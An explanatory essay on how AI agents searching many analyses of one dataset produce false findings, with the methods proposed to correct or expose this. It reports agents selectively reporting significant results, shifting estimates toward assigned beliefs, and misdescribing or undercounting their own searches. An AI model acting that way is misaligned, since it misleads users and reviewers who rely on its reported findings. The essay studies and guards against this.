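Sometimes an agent searches over ways of analysing one dataset, and the result it accepts is a finding. Suppose a user asks whether a training programme helps people find work. The agent has to choose an outcome, which participants to include and which background variables to adjust for. Each set of choices is a candidate, its p-value works like a score, and the agent can try another set in seconds.

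If the programme has no effect, each analysis still has a 5% chance of giving a p-value below 0.05. With twenty independent analyses, the chance that at least one does so is 64%, the same as for twenty wrong patches that each have a 5% chance of passing. Analyses of the same data are usually correlated, though, because they share participants and variables. These are the figures for twenty normally distributed test statistics with the same correlation between every pair:

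| Correlation | Chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 | Average number below 0.05 when there is at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 42% | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 16% | 6.4 |
| 1 | 5% | 20 |

A search across correlated analyses is less likely to produce a false finding than a search across the same number of independent ones, but when it does, similar analyses tend to produce it too. If an agent reports that six other analyses gave the same answer, all seven may reflect the same chance pattern in the data.

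Dividing the 5% limit among the twenty analyses also works here, however correlated they are, but only if the agent chooses all twenty before seeing the data, which agents rarely do.

### Opposing beliefs, same data

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) tested whether an agent's assigned beliefs affect the analysis it reports. They gave agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same data and question but different *personas*, short paragraphs that each stated a belief. For one of the four questions, whether immigration affects public support for the welfare state, some agents had a pro-immigration persona and others an anti-immigration one. Every persona ended with the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and none told the agent to look for a particular result.

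Each persona had 20 agents. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, with all its earlier results in view, and then chose one of the 100 models to report.

42 human research teams had already analysed the same survey. The average estimates of teams with opposing views differed by 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points of welfare support for each one-point rise in the immigrant share. The agents' estimates differed by 0.020, 72% of the human gap. When the researchers shuffled the immigration figures at random to remove any relationship, a gap of 0.008 remained.

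The gap was close to zero in the first round, grew as the agents explored, and widened again when each agent chose what to report. When an anti-immigration agent and a pro-immigration agent got nearly identical negative estimates, the first treated its estimates as evidence, while the second suspected differences between countries and adjusted for them.

A reader of the final reports would have had trouble noticing this. Across all four questions, a different AI model checked the reported analyses for major errors and passed 86% of them. Human experts rated a sample of 40, and 78% of those were passed by most of the experts who rated them. The reviewers saw a summary of the chosen analysis but not the 99 that the agent had left out.

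### Placing a result among the alternatives

Miao and colleagues propose the *m-value* to measure how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could reasonably have run. A p-value imagines new data with the analysis fixed, whereas an m-value imagines another analysis with the data fixed. If t is the reported statistic and T the same statistic from an alternative analysis, then

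m = 2 × min(share of analyses with T ≤ t, share with T ≥ t).

If only 20 of 1,000 alternatives give a result at least as high as the reported one, the m-value is 0.04.

The alternatives come from a procedure called the *Agentic Bootstrap*:

1. A language model writes personas with opposing beliefs, plus a neutral one.
2. Several agents with each persona analyse the data, and the software logs every analysis they fit.
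3. A separate AI reviewer removes analyses with major errors.
4. The m-value is the reported result's position among those that remain.

For the immigration question, this produced 4,392 analyses and cost about $100. The middle 95% of their *z-scores* (estimates divided by their standard errors) ran from −5.3 to 2.9. The same data could therefore support a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one.

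Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by the human teams. If these had been typical of the agents' analyses, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents. The pattern fits selective reporting, but differences in method could explain part of it, since about a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried.

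A result with a small m-value can still be right, because the best analysis may be an unusual one. All the analyses may share a flaw, so a large m-value does not prove a result right. The m-value also depends on the choice of personas. Adding agents with more extreme views would make an extreme result look more ordinary, even if the result and the data stayed the same.

Newer models may no longer show the persona effect. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) repeated the immigration experiment and found a similar gap with Sonnet 4.6. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result in line with its persona. But GPT-6-Luna still selected significant results when the researchers asked it for one "compelling, defensible finding" from simulated trials in which the treatment did nothing. It reported a p-value below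 0.05 in 97 of 99 trials.

### Measuring how strongly an agent selects

Gunsilius and colleagues correct a p-value by rerunning the agent that produced it. Let p be the reported p-value. Let a₁ be the chance that the agent picks the same analysis on a dataset where that analysis gives a p-value of p or less, and a₀ the chance that it does so on any other dataset. The corrected p-value is

p·a₁ / (p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀).

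When there is no effect, a share p of datasets give a result at least as favourable as the reported one. The agent reports this analysis with probability a₁ on those datasets and a₀ on the rest. The corrected p-value is the share of results at least that favourable among the datasets on which the agent would have reported this analysis, which is p·a₁ / (p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀). If the agent's choice doesn't depend on the result, a₁ equals a₀ and the p-value stays the same. If the agent reports the analysis only when the result is at least that favourable, a₀ is zero and the corrected p-value is 1.

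The method estimates the two chances as follows:

1. The agent analyses the full dataset and saves its code.
2. The researcher draws many random subsets of the data, runs the saved code on each, and sorts them by whether the p-value is at most p.
3. A fresh copy of the agent, with the original prompt, analyses subsets from both groups.
4. Each copy states its analysis and then judges whether it matches the original. The shares that match are the estimates of a₁ and a₀.

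In one test, GPT-6-Luna was asked for the most compelling finding in the immigration data. It reported that support for government help for the unemployed was lower where there were more immigrants, with a p-value of 0.0123. Copies of the agent chose the same analysis on 79 of 500 favourable subsets and 32 of 500 other subsets, which raises the p-value to 0.030. In its log, the agent described its other regressions as a "breadth check" and not a decision driven by results. The finding had an m-value of 0.23, so it was not unusual among the alternatives, even though the agent selected it partly for its significance.

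On the simulated trials with no effect, the correction reduced the share of false findings from 98% to 5.1%. On data from three published studies, with a shuffled or invented treatment, it reduced the share from 97% to 5.9%. Each simulated result took 640 reruns of the agent. In 19 of the 99 trials, no rerun chose the original analysis, so the method produced no estimate and treated the result as not significant.

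The correction assumes that the agent selects analyses in the same way on a subset as on the full data, even though the subsets in these tests were only a tenth of the size. If the agent favors a different analysis only when the dataset is large, the correction can be wrong, and more reruns won't fix it. The agent must also describe and match its analyses accurately. The method doesn't cover selection by the user, who might read a disappointing report, change the prompt and start again.

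### The same agent can behave differently elsewhere

Other models also reported nonexistent effects in the simulated trials. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5.5 74% and GPT-6.1-Sol 88%.

The models ranked differently when Gunsilius and colleagues gave them data from a well-known 1994 study of minimum wages and asked for the most statistically compelling result. The three GPT-6.1 and GPT-6 models they tried were 1.7 to 2.0 times as likely to report their chosen analysis when it looked favourable as they were overall. For Sonnet 5.5, this ratio was almost exactly 1. Sonnet declined to lead with the smallest p-value from "about 30 looks" because that would overstate the evidence. It mentioned the original study in 18.7% of its logs, but disguising the data barely changed the ratio. Sonnet did select favourable results in the simulated trials, so an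 operator who had tested it only on the minimum-wage data would have wrongly concluded that it never does.

Many agents try to correct for their own search by counting the analyses they ran. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. On subsets of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194. These counts are wrong because they leave out the analyses the agent would have run if its early results had been different. Across all the reruns, 129 distinct analyses were reported, so correcting for only 26 guaranteed nothing, even though it was enough to wipe out the finding. The correction based on reruns gave a p-value of 0.053.

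Agents also apply these corrections inconsistently. In the simulated trials, GPT-6-Luna corrected 58% of its significant findings, and the other three models corrected nearly all of theirs. None ever gave the corrected p-value as the headline result.

### Committing to a model that doesn't exist yet

Researchers guard against selective analysis with *preregistration*, publishing a time-stamped plan before they collect the data. This offers little protection when a language model does the measuring, because the researcher can try out prompts before registering one. Suppose a model uses food diaries to judge which of two days each person ate less. The researcher can reword the prompt until the model tends to pick the day that fell after a diet programme began.

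Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) suggest in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that researchers register the prompt, settings, analysis and a rule for which future models are eligible, then run the study on the first eligible model released afterwards. The median wait was about ten days in the period the paper covers.

Thomas and colleagues tested this on 20 models with 11 combinations of prompt and settings. One task used food diaries from people who had received no diet programme, so the later day should have come out lower about half the time. In the other, the models had to identify which of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, and the correct answer was none. A combination counted as producing a false effect if the later day came out lower at least 53% of the time, or if the model attributed at least 3% of the reviews to AI. The false effect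 disappeared on the next model in 32 of 44 cases for the diaries and 17 of 23 for the reviews. In the part of the experiment they had preregistered, it disappeared in 6 of 7 cases.

Most of these false effects were small. Only two of the 44 cases reached the 59% that an ordinary significance test would require with 100 diary pairs. The experiment provides evidence that small shifts often fail to repeat, but weaker evidence that the method stops a determined researcher with a strongly biased prompt. The method also can't remove a bias that old and new models share.

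Preregistering for a later model protects the measurement step, but it does not protect against an agent searching through regressions on an existing dataset, because the same regression gives the same p-value whichever model runs it. Such an agent needs a fixed analysis and data it has not seen.

### Trying to break the finding

In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) argue that an agent should put its effort into refuting a claim before anyone accepts it. They asked two agents to analyse the same US health survey. One had to show that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had to show no relationship. Both succeeded using defensible methods, with p-values of 0.0006 and 0.855.

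These results conflict less than they seem. The first agent estimated that symptoms fall by 0.0045 points per unit of vitamin D, and the second agent's 95% interval, from −0.0050 to 0.0060, includes that estimate. The second agent found "no evidence" partly because it chose an analysis with a much wider margin of error. A critic that compared intervals as well as p-values would have caught this.

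Fa and Culjak propose that every claim from an agent's analysis should come with the best attempts to refute it, such as checks for confounding, biased samples or dependence on arbitrary choices. Journals could ask for runnable code so that reviewers' agents can try to refute the claim too. They argue for this partly because an agent that can produce a hundred analyses supporting a claim with little effort can just as easily produce a hundred that try to refute it.

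Hostile reanalysis can expose a finding that depends on one odd choice, but it can't settle a question when the data are insufficient. If people who spend more time outdoors have both more vitamin D and better moods, and the survey didn't record time outdoors, no reanalysis can separate the effect of vitamin D from that of time outdoors, but a trial that gives vitamin D to randomly chosen people could. For this reason Fa and Culjak would treat an agent's findings as hypotheses until an experiment confirms them. Surviving hostile reanalysis also doesn't by itself establish an error rate, because the agent may have chosen reanalyses that were unlikely to expose a problem.

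### Logging, confirming or correcting

The simulated trials allow a direct comparison between testing the chosen analysis on new data and correcting its p-value. Each trial had 2,000 participants, and in some of them the programme really did raise employment. These are the shares of trials in which each method reported a significant result:

| Method | No effect | Employment up 6.2 points | Employment up 9.6 points |
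|---|---|---|---|
| One test planned in advance | 5% by design | 79% | 99% |
| Agent's own p-value | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Agent's chosen analysis on 2,000 new participants | 4–6% | 68% | 98% |
| Corrected p-value, 240 reruns | 2% | 49% | 88% |

Collecting new data works better, but it doubles the number of participants. If no more participants are available, the researcher can hide half the data from the agent and use it for confirmation. A planned test with an 80% chance of detecting an effect on the full dataset has about a 51% chance on half of it, so splitting loses roughly as much power as the correction does. Splitting is much simpler, needs no reruns and makes no assumptions about how the agent selects results. The correction is most useful when the agent has already seen all the data.

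Picking an analysis for its small p-value inflates the estimate of the effect's size, a bias called the winner's curse. Correcting the p-value doesn't change that estimate, so only new or held-out data can give a fair one.

A log of every attempt takes almost no effort to keep, and it lets a reader see whether the finding depends on one choice of outcome or sample. It doesn't provide an error rate, and it can't include the analyses the agent would have tried on different data. The software should keep the log, since the agents' own accounts of their searches were unreliable.

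### What to report with a finding

The number of attempts should include every run by every agent that worked on the question, even runs the user discarded. The report should also describe what varied between attempts, because thirty regressions that differ only in their background variables are a much narrower search than thirty regressions on different outcomes. If the user changed the prompt after seeing a result, the report should include that too.

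The number of analyses an agent ran can mislead readers if the report omits the stopping rule. Suppose an agent stops at the first p-value below 0.05 and finds one on its third independent analysis. If there are no real effects, the chance of a false finding within three analyses is 14%. But if the agent would have continued to 50, its search had a 92% chance of producing one. The report should therefore give the maximum number of analyses the agent would have run as well as the number it did run, and say whether it added data between analyses.

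The report should give the estimate from unused data and its interval, whatever the result, using the analysis exactly as the agent fixed it beforehand. It should also state how often anyone has used those data before. If no unused data are available, the finding is exploratory, and the report can include a corrected p-value or an m-value, along with the model, prompt and personas used in the calculation.

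For the training programme, the report might say that one agent ran 34 regressions, out of a planned maximum of 40, on three outcomes and chose employment after a year because it had the smallest p-value. In the data the agent searched, which covered 2,000 participants, the programme raised employment by an estimated 6 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.007. The same regression on data from 1,000 other participants gave an estimate of 3 points, with a 95% interval from −3 to 9. A user who saw only the first estimate might expand the programme, but would probably want a larger trial first if they saw both.
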